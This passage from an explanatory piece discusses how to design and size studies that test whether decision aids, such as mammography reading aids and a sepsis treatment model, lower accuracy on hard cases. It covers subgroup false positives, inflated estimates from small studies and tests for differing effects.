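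Whether this is worth the money depends on the size of the harm. If the aid lowers sensitivity by 5 percentage points for a tenth of cancers, it causes about one more missed cancer per 22,000 women screened, and it may find more than one extra cancer among the rest.

Dividing the data also creates false alarms. If an aid has no effect and researchers test ten independent subgroups, they have a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. A stricter significance threshold reduces this risk but requires more data. With four subgroups and 20 readers, it raises the number of hard cancers needed in each subgroup from about 190 to about 360.

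A small study that finds harm will probably exaggerate it. With the British trial's 50 readers and 15 harder cancers, a loss has to reach almost 9 points to be statistically significant, so a true loss of 5 points would either go undetected or look nearly twice as large.

Researchers also need to test directly whether the effect of advice differs between hard and easy cases, because a significant loss on hard cases and no significant change on easy ones do not prove that it does. Sivaraman and colleagues ran such a test when they compared their sepsis model's recommendations with the treatments that 6,928 patients had received. The model did better overall, but its advantage was significantly smaller for two of four kinds of complex case. The advantage was no smaller for the most severely ill patients, so using severity as the measure of difficulty would have hidden the problem.

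Detecting larger harms takes a much smaller study. Under the same assumptions, a study with ten readers and 20 hard cancers would usually detect a loss of 15 points, about the size of the one reported for the six skilled readers in the British trial. Researchers could find ten such readers by testing about 80 readers on other mammograms. The ten would then read the 20 hard cancers, mixed with ordinary cases, with and without an aid.
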